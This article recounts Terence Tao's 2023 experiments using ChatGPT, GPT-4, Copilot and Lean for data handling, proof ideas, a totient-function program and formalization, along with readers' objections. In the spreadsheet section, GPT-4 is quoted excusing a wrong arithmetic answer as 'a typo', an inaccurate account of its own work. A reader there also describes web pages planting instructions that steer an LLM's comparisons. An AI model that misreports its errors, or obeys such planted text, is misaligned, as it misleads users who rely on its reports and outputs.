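# Terence Tao's 2023 experiments with GPT-4 and other chatbots in mathematics

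## The first chatbot tests, March 2023

Terence Tao is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. During 2023 he tried several artificial intelligence tools in his own work, chiefly the chatbot ChatGPT, and described the results in short public posts on Mathstodon, a social network server for mathematicians. The posts describe single trials, not a controlled study, and they are valuable because Tao can judge the answers.

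Tao's trials began shortly after a February 2023 workshop on machine-assisted proofs at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics. He was the lead organizer and posted a running commentary on the talks, most of which concerned software that checks proofs. Leo de Moura presented Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Tao noted that it would allow enormous collaborations in which nobody has to trust the individual contributors, because Lean verifies what each one adds. Tony Wu spoke about language models that write informal proofs of problems from high school up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a separate program translates them into a form that a computer can verify. Tao's March tests used a chatbot alone, without software to verify its answers.

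### What ChatGPT was in March 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict text. Given a written request, or prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Science Focus, a magazine from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives an example using GPT-2, an early and simple model. After the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to", GPT-2 lists candidate next words with a probability for each. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. According to *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023), models of that time had billions of parameters, and their training texts included collections such as the 800-gigabyte Pile.

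Nothing in this procedure tests whether a sentence is true. The mathematician Keith Devlin made this point in a column for the Mathematical Association of America, comparing ChatGPT to auto-complete. He also described the prediction as a search through a large corpus, which is a little misleading because an LLM without a separate search tool looks nothing up when it answers. It uses only its parameters, which reproduce common material well and rare material badly. If a user requests a rarely discussed theorem, the LLM still produces a plausible continuation, with hypotheses, a formula and perhaps a name. Fluent output that is false or made up is usually called hallucination.

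Chatbots can give plausible but wrong answers to easy questions too. The University of Oxford's computer science department gives the example of the integral of 1/(2 + ln(3/2)). The expression is a constant, about 0.416, so its integral is about 0.416x plus a constant. The ChatGPT version of 3 May 2023 began its answer by stating that the integral has no expression in elementary functions. Such statements are common in discussions of difficult integrals, which is presumably why the model produced one here.

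OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Math Scholar's *Can ChatGPT prove math theorems?* described it in February 2023 as a tool with a dialogue format that let users ask follow-up questions and get it to admit mistakes. ChatGPT ran on models of the GPT-3.5 family until mid-March, when OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, became available. The product changed from month to month, and *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* tested the versions of 9 January and 30 January 2023 as separate systems, with GPT-4 as a third.

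People disagreed about how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5. Under Tao's post of 9 April 2023, readers tested chatbots by asking for a proof that the average of two consecutive odd primes is never prime. The proof takes one line, since the average lies strictly between the two primes and no prime lies between consecutive primes. One reader called GPT-4 "worlds away" from GPT-3.5 and posted its answer, which relied on the claim that the average must be even. Another pointed out that the average of 7 and 11 is 9, which is odd. After more prompting, GPT-4 dropped the false claim but still could not finish the proof, although it answered correctly when the reader asked directly whether a prime could lie between two consecutive primes.

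### A question about Cramér's theorem

Tao's first recorded test dates from about 1 March 2023. He asked a chatbot a vaguely worded mathematical question that a specialist could answer by recognizing a suitable theorem from the literature, in this case Cramér's theorem. The chatbot did not find it. In September 2024, when he put the question to a newer model, Tao wrote that GPT had originally mentioned some relevant concepts but that "the details were hallucinated nonsense" (quoted in The Stack). Tao called the earlier system only "GPT", but Jiqizhixin (2023), a Chinese technology news site, identified the tool in his early mathematical trials as ChatGPT. The underlying model was most likely GPT-3.5, since the test came about two weeks before the release of GPT-4.

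The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér published the theorem in 1938. It concerns averages of many independent random quantities. By the law of large numbers, such an average settles near its expected value. Cramér's theorem describes how quickly the chance of a large departure from that value shrinks as the number of quantities grows. For example, the chance of getting at least 60% heads in n tosses of a fair coin falls roughly like exp(−0.0201n).

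The number 0.0201 comes out of a short calculation. Let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For any positive number t, the expected value of exp(tX) is M(t) = (1 + exp(t))/2. Markov's inequality, a basic bound on how often a positive quantity can be large, then shows that the chance of at least 60% heads is no greater than

exp(−n × [0.6t − log M(t)]).

The bound holds for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the bracket largest. Here that is t = log 1.5, about 0.4055, and the bracket is 0.6 × 0.4055 − log 1.25 = 0.0201. This gives only an upper limit on the chance. The harder half of the theorem shows that the chance does not shrink at a faster exponential rate. For a general threshold a above the expected value, the rate is the maximum over t of ta − log M(t). Under mild conditions, the same method works for dice, waiting times or insurance claims, each with its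 own M.

The estimate exp(−0.0201n) is rough because the theorem ignores a factor that varies slowly with n. The theorem does get the exponent right, which is what matters when n is large. With 100 tosses, the actual chance of at least 60 heads is about 2.8%, while the formula gives 13%. With 1,000 tosses, the actual chance of at least 600 heads is about 1.4 in ten billion, while the formula gives 18 in ten billion.

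An answer in this area can use the right concepts and still get the details wrong. The more familiar central limit theorem describes the ordinary scatter of an average with a bell curve, and someone careless might extend that curve to rare events. For 60% heads this gives a rate of 0.0200, which is almost correct. For 90% heads it gives 0.32 instead of 0.368, and after 100 tosses the two formulas differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Such an answer would mention independent variables, exponential decay and Gaussian tails, which are all relevant, but its formula would be wrong, and a reader who did not already know Cramér's theorem would have little reason to object.

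### Finding a theorem without its name

Anyone who knows the name of Cramér's theorem can find it in seconds, but people who need it often have only a description, such as "how fast does the chance of an unusual average go to zero?" A textbook is likely to state the result in terms of i.i.d. random variables, a rate function and a Legendre transform. The description shares almost no words with that statement, so a keyword search is unlikely to find it. Remembering only Cramér's name is of limited help, because it is also attached to the Cramér–Rao bound in statistics, a decomposition theorem for the normal distribution and a conjecture about gaps between primes. The searcher needs semantic search, which finds a theorem or paper from a loose description of its meaning.

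*Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) measured how difficult this is. Three research mathematicians helped the team assemble 111 descriptions of theorems, written from memory, which the team then tried on several tools. The search page of arXiv, the online archive where mathematicians post their papers, placed the right paper among its first 20 results for fewer than 3% of the descriptions. It does not search the body of a paper, so it cannot find a lemma that appears only on page 30. Google found the right paper for 37.8%. Two chatbots with web access had a stricter task, which was to name the exact theorem. ChatGPT 5.2 included it among 20 answers for 19.8% of the descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 27.0%. Sometimes a chatbot described the right result but gave it the wrong number, which the team counted as a miss.

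Their own system reached 45.0% on the stricter task. An LLM first writes a short plain-English description of each of 9.2 million theorems. A second model converts these descriptions, and later the user's question, into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. The system then returns the theorems nearest to the question. The queries concerned specialist results from research papers, so the percentages don't show how well a 2026 chatbot would do on a textbook theorem like Cramér's. Still, judging by these results, Tao seems to have picked a hard kind of task, one that ordinary search tools handled poorly three years later.

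Jiqizhixin reported that Tao found the early results less than satisfactory but did not dismiss the chatbot. He thought that LLMs could do a partial form of semantic search and supply hints. This seems right, because hints are easier to check than full theorems. If a chatbot suggests "large deviations", a mathematician can look the term up in a reliable book and find out within minutes whether it helps. If it states a full theorem, someone has to find the real theorem or prove the statement, so the chatbot saves very little work.

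### Functions and probability kernels

Around 5 March, a few days after the Cramér test, Tao posted a general account of how AI tools differ from ordinary software. Ordinary software, he wrote, resembles a function f from a set X of inputs to a set Y of outputs. It reliably returns one output, f(x), for each valid input x, and returns nothing or nonsense for an input outside its domain. His example was the compiler for LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to typeset papers. Correctly formatted code, with the necessary packages installed, produces the same perfect PDF every time, while a misplaced brace may produce an error message or a badly mangled page. Such failures are usually easy to notice, even if they may be hard to fix.

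Tao described an AI tool as more like a probability kernel than a function. A kernel assigns each input x a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output, and each use of the tool draws one output at random from that distribution. Tao supposed that the distribution is somewhat concentrated around the perfect result f(x), with random deviations that are often subtle enough for the output to resemble f(x) until someone inspects it closely. The tool does, however, handle noisy or badly formatted input far better than a compiler.

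An ordinary function is the special case in which the distribution puts all its weight on one output. The comparison also fits how an LLM literally works, since a chatbot normally picks its words at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can give different answers.

Tao concluded that people would have to fit AI tools into their work differently. He wrote that an AI compiler from LaTeX to PDF would be useful, though not in a "click once and forget" fashion, because the user would have to look at each result and ask for changes. He returned to the contrast in June. *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023) listed the reliability of individual software tools among the things that decades of information technology have trained people to expect. His more specific rules for checking output came that autumn.

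The mathematician John Baez replied that a kernel may be the easiest way to model even a fully deterministic program, if the function it computes is too complicated to understand. He had in mind chaotic processes, where a tiny change in the input alters the output unpredictably. Even with a chatbot's random draws switched off, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer, a slight rewording could still give a quite different one, and the user could not foresee which wording would work. For both chaotic and very resource-intensive functions, another reader suggested saving a good output, ideally in a form that remains useful when the input changes a little, to avoid running the process again.

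The most serious objection in the thread concerned the phrase about concentration around the perfect result. One reader called this a huge assumption, because the average output might not resemble the right answer. "Close" could mean close in meaning or merely close in the statistics of the words, which is what the model's training rewards. The reader's example was negation, which LLMs of the time handled badly. A sentence and its denial differ by one short word but have opposite meanings. Tao's own test from the same week supports the objection, since the answer to the Cramér question used nearly the right vocabulary but its details were nonsense. The kernel description still holds, because a kernel can have its weight anywhere, but it does not follow in general that the typical output is roughly right and only needs touching up. That depends on the task, and a user has to check case by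 case.

Another respondent thought of the model as drawing from texts that a person might plausibly write about the key words in a question. Most people, even very intelligent ones, would not write correct mathematics, so the respondent suggested phrasing the prompt in the jargon of a community that would, to make the model draw more from that community's writing. If that is right, Tao's vaguely worded question was close to a worst case, and an expert who already knows part of the answer will get better results than a beginner.

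Other readers thought that Tao had made ordinary software sound more predictable than it is. One argued that most programs are functions only if X includes something close to the state of the whole universe, since their behaviour depends on much more than the file the user supplies. A LaTeX document, for example, may not compile the same way on a new computer. Tao had partly allowed for this with his condition about packages and updates, however, and the objection does not affect his observation that a compiler's failures tend to be visible.

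Floating-point arithmetic, the approximate arithmetic that computers use for real numbers, is a better counterexample on that point. One reader noted that a floating-point answer can be completely wrong without any sign of it, unless someone has proved something about the program, which people mostly do not do. A second reader accepted the likeness but answered that such proofs are at least possible, since many widely used mathematical packages have proven error bounds or can estimate their own error. This reader was unsure whether the same could be said of machine learning.

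## GPT-4 for data, drafts, searches and proof ideas, spring 2023

Tao (2023) wrote in a June blog post that the organizers of Microsoft's AI Anthology had asked him in March 2023 to try an early access version of GPT-4 and write a short essay about it. They asked contributors how the technology and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society might best guide it so that humanity gets the most benefit. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, edited the collection of twenty essays. Tao's essay, *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, appeared on 12 June.

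Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so readers may wonder how independent the essays were. According to a note under his essay, Tao took part voluntarily and was not paid. The essay is favourable on the whole, though Tao warns that the model's mathematics often turns out to be nonsense on close reading. He covers everyday office work as well as research because the two questions were so broad.

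### Counting congress speakers

Tao first found GPT-4 clearly useful for clerical work. He chaired the Structure Committee of the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest conference, and needed statistics on the roughly 200 speakers at the previous congress, such as how many each subject section had, allowing for some who belonged to more than one. The data were in tables on several web pages and in PDFs.

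On 9 April Tao (2023) reported that GPT-4 had turned the tables into data for a spreadsheet and supplied the spreadsheet functions for the counts he wanted. The work took a few minutes, whereas in the past he would have typed in the data by hand and looked up the functions. He wrote that this was the first day he could "definitively say" that GPT-4 had saved him a significant amount of tedious work. The only tedious part left was copying and pasting between the sources, the chatbot and the spreadsheet, and he looked forward to software with built-in AI, which would remove that step.

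A reader asked Tao whether he was sure that GPT-4 had done the job correctly, and whether he had spot-checked the results, now trusted it with such tasks, or didn't mind a few small errors. Tao answered "Yes, yes, and yes", and added that there were some obvious checksums, such as computing the total number of speakers in several different ways.

For example, if there are 200 speakers and 12 of them belong to two sections, the section counts add up to 212 because they include those 12 people twice. Subtracting 12 should give the number of names on the original web pages. If GPT-4 lost a row while copying a table, the totals would disagree, provided that one of them came from the original pages and not from the spreadsheet. If it moved a speaker from algebra to number theory, the totals would still agree, and only comparing individual rows with the source would reveal the mistake. The check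 was still a good one for rough statistics.

Having the spreadsheet do the arithmetic also helped. *Machine assisted proof* (Tao, 2024) repeats an example from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues in which GPT-4 calculated by itself. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 120, then gave a step-by-step justification that arrived at the correct answer, 92. When the researchers pointed out the discrepancy, it replied that the first answer was a typo. A spreadsheet formula gives the same result every time, so in the terms of Tao's March comparison it is a function, even if a probability kernel wrote it.

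One reader had tried almost the same task with GPT-3.5 and found it was not worth the time, because the model made more and bigger mistakes than the reader would have made by hand. Another warned that a web page can contain text that an LLM treats as instructions, which a restaurant could use to make the model leave its competitors out of a comparison. This reader suggested having the LLM write code to process the data instead of processing the data itself. Tao's congress tables were unlikely to contain anything hostile, but the warning applies to his hope for AI inside every program. A third reader objected that such programs would constantly send their users' information to OpenAI or another company.

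Tao also had GPT-4 turn references scraped from the internet into a LaTeX bibliography, giving it a few examples of the format he wanted. According to Tao, it often got such tasks right or nearly right on the first attempt. Errors may be harder to notice than in the congress data, because a bibliography has no total to check and a wrong page number looks plausible.

### Reading, searching and drafting

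For the anthology essay, Tao gave GPT-4 the first few pages of a recent mathematics preprint, a paper posted before peer review. GPT-4 produced half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk on the paper. Tao planned to use similar prompts to prepare his own talks and to start reading technically complex papers. Errors do little harm in this task because GPT-4 does not have to judge whether any proof is correct. The reader looks for answers to the good questions in the paper and loses only a moment on a poor one.

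At first Tao made his prompts as precise as possible, as he would when programming, but he got the best results when he gave up that caution and pasted in large amounts of raw text. This agrees with his remark in March that AI tools handle badly formatted input well. The Cramér question was also loosely worded, but it failed, probably because, unlike a pasted preprint, it did not contain the material the LLM needed.

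By June, Tao routinely asked GPT-4 casual questions that he would previously have turned into careful search queries. The essay gives no examples and no error rate. A search engine at least shows where its information comes from. In a panel discussion with Tao that OpenAI (2023) published in October, one of the company's researchers described using ChatGPT for questions about history, diseases and medicines. The researcher sometimes noticed confident but wrong answers on familiar subjects and was comfortable with the risk. That risk is less acceptable when choosing a medicine than when asking out of curiosity.

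GPT-4 was of limited help in searching the research literature. Tao wrote on 19 June that it could sometimes suggest relevant references, but that he already knew most of them and that less relevant ones were mixed in. Researchers in other fields found that year that ChatGPT cited papers that did not exist, often under the names of real authors. An expert who recognizes most of a list can quickly pick out a suspicious entry without looking up every one, as an outsider would have to.

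In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao recalled that the failed answer to the Cramér test mentioned the logarithmic moment generating function, the log M(t) in the coin-tossing calculation, which could have led a reader to the theorem. He attributed the answer to GPT-4, although the date of the test suggests GPT-3.5. He may already have had early access to GPT-4, or he may have used the name loosely when writing a year later.

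A reader of the blog asked whether models like GPT-4 could help with peer review. Tao did not expect unassisted error checking to be feasible any time soon. More modestly, he suggested using ChatPDF, a service that answers questions about a document, to summarize a paper's main results and proof methods. He gave no example of a summary that he had checked.

Tao had also asked GPT-4 for first drafts of complex documents, but he didn't say how much of them he kept. For the anthology, he gave GPT-4 the same two questions as the human contributors, told it to play the role of a research mathematician and asked for an essay. He wrote his own essay independently, then showed it to GPT-4 and asked the model either to rewrite its essay in his style or to copyedit his. He posted the results on his blog and judged them "reasonably well written and on topic, but not exceptional in content". Fluent writing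 counts for more in an essay on human flourishing than in a proof, because the essay has no single correct answer. Even so, GPT-4 had no experience of its own, whereas Tao could report what had happened when he used the model at work.

### Asking GPT-4 to act as a colleague

Asking chatbots directly for solutions went badly. In June Tao called the LLMs of the time "still quite terrible" at solving research problems. On the OpenAI panel he compared GPT to an undergraduate with superficial knowledge who improvises at the board, producing answers that are sometimes correct, sometimes almost correct and sometimes nonsense. There were exceptions, such as a complete and correct GPT-4 proof that Bubeck and colleagues recorded for a 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that was not in its training data. In a long argument, however, one mistake tends to lead to more unless somebody corrects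 each step.

Tao therefore asked GPT-4 to act as a collaborator who suggests techniques and directions but does not attempt a solution. In one experiment, he did this while trying to prove a combinatorial identity, an equation between two expressions of the kind that arise in counting problems. He already had a few ideas for the proof.

Most of GPT-4's suggestions did not help. Tao had already considered induction, numerical experiments and asymptotic analysis, which studies how expressions behave as a number grows large. Other suggestions were generic, such as simplifying the expressions, looking for similar problems and understanding the question. But GPT-4 also suggested generating functions, which Tao had overlooked, and they solved the problem fairly easily.

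A generating function writes a sequence of numbers as a single expression, with the numbers as the coefficients of powers of x. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 3, 1 becomes 1 + 3x + 3x² + x³, or (1 + x)³. This can turn a complicated statement about the sequence into simple algebra.

Tao's accounts in the article and on the panel do not state his identity, but a textbook one shows how the suggested methods differ. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k objects from n. The identity is

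C(n, 0)² + C(n, 1)² + … + C(n, n)² = C(2n, n).

Numerical experiments support the identity. For n = 3 the left side is 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20, which equals C(6, 3), but no number of such cases proves the general formula. Asymptotic analysis shows that the right side is close to 4ⁿ/√(πn) when n is large. A similar estimate for the left side could expose a badly wrong formula but not establish exact equality. Induction, which derives each case from the one before, is hard to apply directly because squaring the standard rule C(n + 1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k − 1) produces products of neighbouring terms, and the previous case gives no information about their sum. One would first have to find a stronger statement to prove.

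The proof is short with generating functions. The coefficient of xᵏ in (1 + x)ⁿ is C(n, k), because each way of getting xᵏ is a choice of x from k of the n brackets. In the product of (1 + x)ⁿ with itself, a term in xⁿ arises whenever the first factor contributes xᵏ and the second xⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the coefficient of xⁿ is the sum of C(n, k) × C(n, n − k) over all k. Choosing n − k objects to keep is the same as choosing k to leave out, so C(n, n − k) = C(n, k), and the coefficient is the sum of squares on the left side of the identity. The product is also (1 + x)²ⁿ, in which the coefficient of xⁿ is C(2n, n), so the two sides are equal.

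Someone who has learned this method needs only to be reminded of it, and for Tao two words were enough.

*Machine assisted proof* leaves it slightly unclear who completed the argument, since "ended up solving the problem" could refer to GPT-4 or to the technique. Tao most likely did, because he had asked only for ideas, and on the panel he credited GPT-4 only with the suggestion, which he called an obvious choice in retrospect. He explained that people can get stuck on the first tool that comes to mind. Even a wrong suggestion sometimes helped, because seeing an obviously bad approach made him think of the right one. He compared this to Cunningham's law, an internet saying that the fastest way to get a correct answer is to post an incorrect one.

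### How much one success shows

On 19 June, Tao called the results of the collaborator prompt "only mildly promising". He found GPT-4 an enthusiastic sounding board, but in most cases he already knew its ideas and could evaluate them himself. A few times it suggested a concept that was unexpectedly relevant, though it could not coherently explain why.

By October he sounded more positive. He told the panel that in a list of perhaps eight suggestions, four or five would be obvious ideas that he knew would not work, two would be rubbish, and one or two would be useful ideas he had not thought of. These are rough figures from a conversation, and one or two new ideas in every list would be a lot for an expert. Part of the difference from June may be that in October he was describing times when he had run out of ideas. But two OpenAI researchers on the same panel found GPT less useful for this.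 Jakub Pachocki, who led the training of GPT-4, had not had much success using it to generate ideas, and Daniel Selsam did not use it much for that.

The identity is also an example that Tao selected afterwards, and he described it both on the panel and in the 2024 article. It shows that GPT-4 could supply an idea that a leading mathematician had missed. We can't tell how often this happened, because neither account gives the number of problems on which he tried the prompt without success.

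No one knows what Tao would have done without GPT-4. Generating functions are a standard tool for combinatorial identities, so he might soon have thought of them himself or found them in the table of contents of a combinatorics textbook. Much of what GPT-4 offered in this case read like a checklist. A fairer test would choose a set of problems in advance and compare GPT-4's suggestions with a fixed checklist of common techniques. If the checklist did equally well, the benefit would come from consulting any list.

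Still, the request takes little time. If reading a list takes two minutes and one list in twenty saves two hours of work, the average saving is six minutes per list, three times the time spent reading it. This assumes the reader can dismiss bad suggestions at a glance, since someone who has to try each of them could lose days.

Tao thought the list of suggestions for his identity would probably have been of little use to a novice, who could not judge which of them to pursue. In June he had expected this style of prompting to help junior researchers, or himself when he worked outside his own area. The two opinions are compatible if a junior researcher already has some training. Experts can judge every suggestion but have usually thought of it already, so the people with most to gain are probably between novice and expert, such as a graduate student who can use generating functions but does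 not yet think of them unprompted.

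## Code, Lean and how to check the output, autumn 2023

By October 2023 Tao was using GPT mostly for what he called his secondary tasks, such as coding, organizing a bibliography and unusual LaTeX formatting. He told the OpenAI panel that his own competence at these was "quite low, but still high enough to evaluate the output". He had recently used ChatGPT to write a short program. It got part of the program wrong, and Tao explained publicly how he tested the repaired version.

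### A program for Euler's totient function

Euler's totient function φ(n) counts the integers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. For example, φ(10) = 4, because only 1, 3, 7 and 9 qualify. The function tends to grow with n, but it sometimes decreases, as it does from φ(9) = 6 to φ(10) = 4. M(n) is the length of the longest subsequence of 1, 2, …, n on which φ never decreases. A subsequence keeps the integers in order but may skip some of them.

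Around 1 September Tao asked ChatGPT for code to compute M(n). Its routine for φ was correct, but so clever that he had to stare at it for a few minutes to see why it worked. One common short routine, not necessarily the one he received, starts with n and subtracts 1/p of the current value for each prime p that divides n. For 12, it subtracts half, leaving 6, and then a third, leaving φ(12) = 4.

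The code for M(n) was slightly off, because it considered only runs of consecutive integers. The difference shows up quickly:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(n) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Longest run of consecutive integers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M(n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

At n = 6 the totient drops from 4 to 2, so a subsequence has to leave out either 5 or 6. That leaves five integers, as many as in the run from 1 to 5, so the two rules give the same answer. At n = 7 their answers differ, because a subsequence can skip 6 and add 7. At n = 10 the correct answer is 7. One such subsequence is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, whose totients are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6.

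The faulty rule is useless for large n. It gives 5 for every n from 5 to 10,000, but the correct value at 10,000 is 1,276. The rule's answer stays at 5 because no later run has more than four integers. From 5 up to 10,000, the totient always drops from the number before a multiple of 6 to the multiple itself, and from 7 onwards it also drops from the first number after a multiple of 6 to the second.

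The code was still close enough for Tao to repair by hand. A standard method, dynamic programming, goes through the integers in order and records for each k the length of the longest valid subsequence ending at k. To find this length, it takes the largest length recorded for any earlier j with φ(j) ≤ φ(k) and adds 1. For k = 10, the eligible integers are 1 to 6 and 8. The largest length among them is 6, recorded at 8, so the length for 10 is 7. M(n) is the largest length recorded up to n.

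Tao estimated that the initial code saved him about half an hour, though he did not also write the program without GPT to compare the times. He expected to use GPT again for similar calculations.

### Testing the repaired code

The computer scientist Talia Ringer asked how he had vetted the patched code, since bugs in AI-generated code can be surprisingly subtle. Tao had made three checks. For n = 6, he had the program print each update and compared the updates with his own hand calculations. For n up to 10, he compared the output with values of M he had calculated by hand. For n = 10,000, he compared it with the value 1,276 that Pollack, Pomerance and Treviño had published in *Sets of monotonicity for Euler's totient function*.

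Both rules give 5 at n = 6, so the final answer cannot reveal the original bug, but the intermediate values can. The longest valid subsequence ending at 6 has five integers (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), while the longest run ending at 6 contains only 6 itself. Inspecting the updates also helped Tao find his own mistake in setting up a two-dimensional array, which arose from the difference between copying data and pointing to it. In Python, a carelessly built grid can repeat one row instead of making separate rows, so a change to one row appears in all of them.

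The published value was the most useful check on the later results, because other people had computed it and it was far beyond what Tao could compute by hand. It gave him a number that did not depend on the program, as he had with the congress data, where he computed totals in several ways. Two errors could cancel out before 10,000, although this is unlikely. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS, 2023) now lists all 10,000 values, so anyone repeating the exercise can check every one.

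The function M came from Tao's research. *Monotone nondecreasing sequences of the Euler totient function* (Tao, 2023), from the same month, proves that M(x) divided by the number of primes up to x tends to 1, which answers a question of Paul Erdős. It is easy to show that M(x) is at least the number of primes up to x, because a prime p has totient p − 1 and so totients increase along the primes. Tao had to show that no other choice of integers gives a much longer sequence. There are 1,229 primes up to 10,000, and M(10,000) is 47 more than that. Pollack and colleagues conjectured that the difference is exactly 64 from 31,957 onwards, which Tao's theorem does not settle. His proof concerns large x and relies on ordinary number theory, so an error in the program would not have affected it.

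### Is it faster to patch code or to write it?

Ringer was also surprised that Tao had found patching the code quicker than writing it from scratch, since Ringer usually found the opposite. Another reader had once asked GPT to code Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, and found debugging the incorrect result harder than writing the routine.

Tao answered that he did not code in Python regularly and could not remember basic syntax, such as how to write a loop. Without a draft, he would have had to search the web for almost every line. For a mathematical proof, where he has much more expertise, he agreed with Ringer that an almost correct argument from GPT would not help him much and that starting from scratch would be more efficient.

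Tao could have saved still more time with Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program. A coauthor of the earlier paper told him that it can compute M(10,000) in one line, using a built-in function for the longest ordered subsequence. Tao then asked GPT for a Mathematica version, and it managed the task, though less concisely. GPT had saved him half an hour compared with writing the Python himself with frequent web searches, but someone fluent in either language would have saved less.

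### Copilot completes an estimate

In the same discussion, a reader recommended GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests the next lines of code or text in an editor. Tao replied that he needed to write code only about once a month, so he preferred to use the quickest solution each time rather than improve his workflow. But he wrote LaTeX every day, and later in September he replaced the editor setup he had used for almost a decade with VS Code, which supports Copilot.

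On the OpenAI panel, Tao described using Copilot while writing a blog post that estimated an integral, which means proving that it is no larger than some bound. He split the integral into three pieces and wrote out the method for the first. Copilot then supplied the estimates for the other two, about two paragraphs of text, and they were completely correct. In *Machine assisted proof*, he tells a very similar story about an expository note, but there Copilot suggests only the estimate for the second piece. He may have had two such experiences or remembered a single one differently.

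A simpler integral, that of 1/(√x(1 + x²)) from 0 to infinity, illustrates what Copilot had to do. Between 0 and 1, one can replace 1 + x² by the smaller number 1, which leaves 1/√x, with integral 2. Above 1, one can replace it by x², which is also smaller, leaving 1/x^(5/2), with integral 2/3. The whole integral is therefore at most 8/3. The two arguments are nearly the same, so the first is a good model for the second, but copying it too literally would fail because replacing 1 + x² by 1 again for x above 1 would give an infinite integral.

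Tao told the panel that mathematicians might soon write out one case in full and let AI solve 999 similar problems. His example supports this only weakly, because Copilot had to continue an argument that Tao had already divided into parts, and he did not say how often it failed. In the 2024 article he called the quality of Copilot's suggestions "highly variable" and said it sped up his writing by a small but noticeable amount.

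### The first weeks with Lean

Tao had helped organize the February workshop on machine-assisted proofs but had not yet learned to use Lean. Hartnett reports in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Tao announced on 9 October that he would finally get acquainted with Lean, "using AI assistance as necessary". Tao told the OpenAI panel that he had started learning a formal proof language a few weeks earlier and that his first theorem, at roughly the level of "one equals one", took about an hour.

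For a real test he chose a ten-page paper of his own, which he had written after finding a question about Maclaurin's inequality on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. The inequality concerns symmetric means, where the kth symmetric mean of n numbers, written sₖ, is the average of all products of k of them. For 1, 2 and 3, these means are 2, 11/3 and 6. Maclaurin's inequality states that for positive numbers the kth root of sₖ never increases with k, and here the roots are 2, about 1.91 and about 1.82. It can fail when some numbers are negative, as with 1 and −1, whose first mean is 0 and second is −1. In the paper, Tao proves a substitute for all real numbers, which bounds the size of later means in terms of two consecutive earlier ones.

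On 21 October Tao (2023) reported that he had formalized one theorem from the paper. The written proof took less than a page, while the Lean version took 200 lines. In the paper he had asserted that the function log(eᵗ + a) is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and applied a standard inequality. Writing out the details in Lean took about 50 lines. Copilot often predicted several lines of such routine work correctly, an ability he called "uncanny", apparently using clues such as the names he gave his theorems.

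Three days later Tao (2023) found an error in his paper. One step used the expression ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)), which is infinite when n = 3 and k = 2 because the denominator is zero. Lean would not accept the step without a proof that n − 3 is positive, and Tao had assumed only that n is greater than 2. The error was easy to repair, since the argument still worked for n of 8 or more and cruder methods could handle the smaller cases.

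On 27 October Tao (2023) wrote that each line of one section had taken about an hour. His ignorance of Lean had slowed him in the first week, but by then the main obstacle was that Lean's automatic tools were less advanced than those of ordinary computer algebra programs. He was stuck for a while on the inequality 2e − 2 ≤ 8(e − 2), which a calculator confirms immediately (e is about 2.718). He proved it using the fact that e is at least 1 + 1 + 1/2, or 2.5, which is enough because the inequality holds whenever e is at least 7/3.

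Tao finished on 6 November. He put the total at perhaps a hundred hours over a month, about 20 times as long as writing the paper in LaTeX. Apart from a few small typos, he found no further errors with Lean. GPT had helped him learn the syntax much faster, and Copilot could often complete one or more lines at a time. Search tools found lemmas that other people had already formalized, but for many unwritten tricks he still had to ask human experts on the Lean community's chat forum. Some of them also wrote improved tools for him during the project. He wrote that he would probably not formalize another paper alone, but that he had enjoyed the collaboration.

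Within days he began a larger Lean project with volunteers, to formalize a new proof in additive combinatorics by him and three co-authors. On 19 November Tao (2023) described a way he had learned to prompt Copilot. After writing one line of Lean, he added a comment in ordinary mathematical English describing a similar line, and Copilot often adapted the first line correctly. For example, once he had formalized a quantity I₁, Copilot could define a similar quantity, I₂, and then adapt an estimate for I₁ to I₂. This is much like what it did with the integral, except that Lean also checked whether the new code was valid.

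### Tao's advice on checking

On the OpenAI panel, Tao said that LLMs let people stretch their skills about one level beyond their normal range. A complete novice can become an advanced beginner, while an expert gains less, though the LLM occasionally fills a gap in their knowledge. He therefore advised using an LLM for work that you do slowly or badly but can still judge. A flawed draft saves little if you are already good at the work, as Tao conceded to Ringer about proofs, and a mistake may go unnoticed if you cannot judge the result. The totient program met both conditions, since Tao could not remember Python's syntax but could work out M(10) by hand. The colleague prompt also depended on his judgement, because he had to pick out the one useful suggestion.

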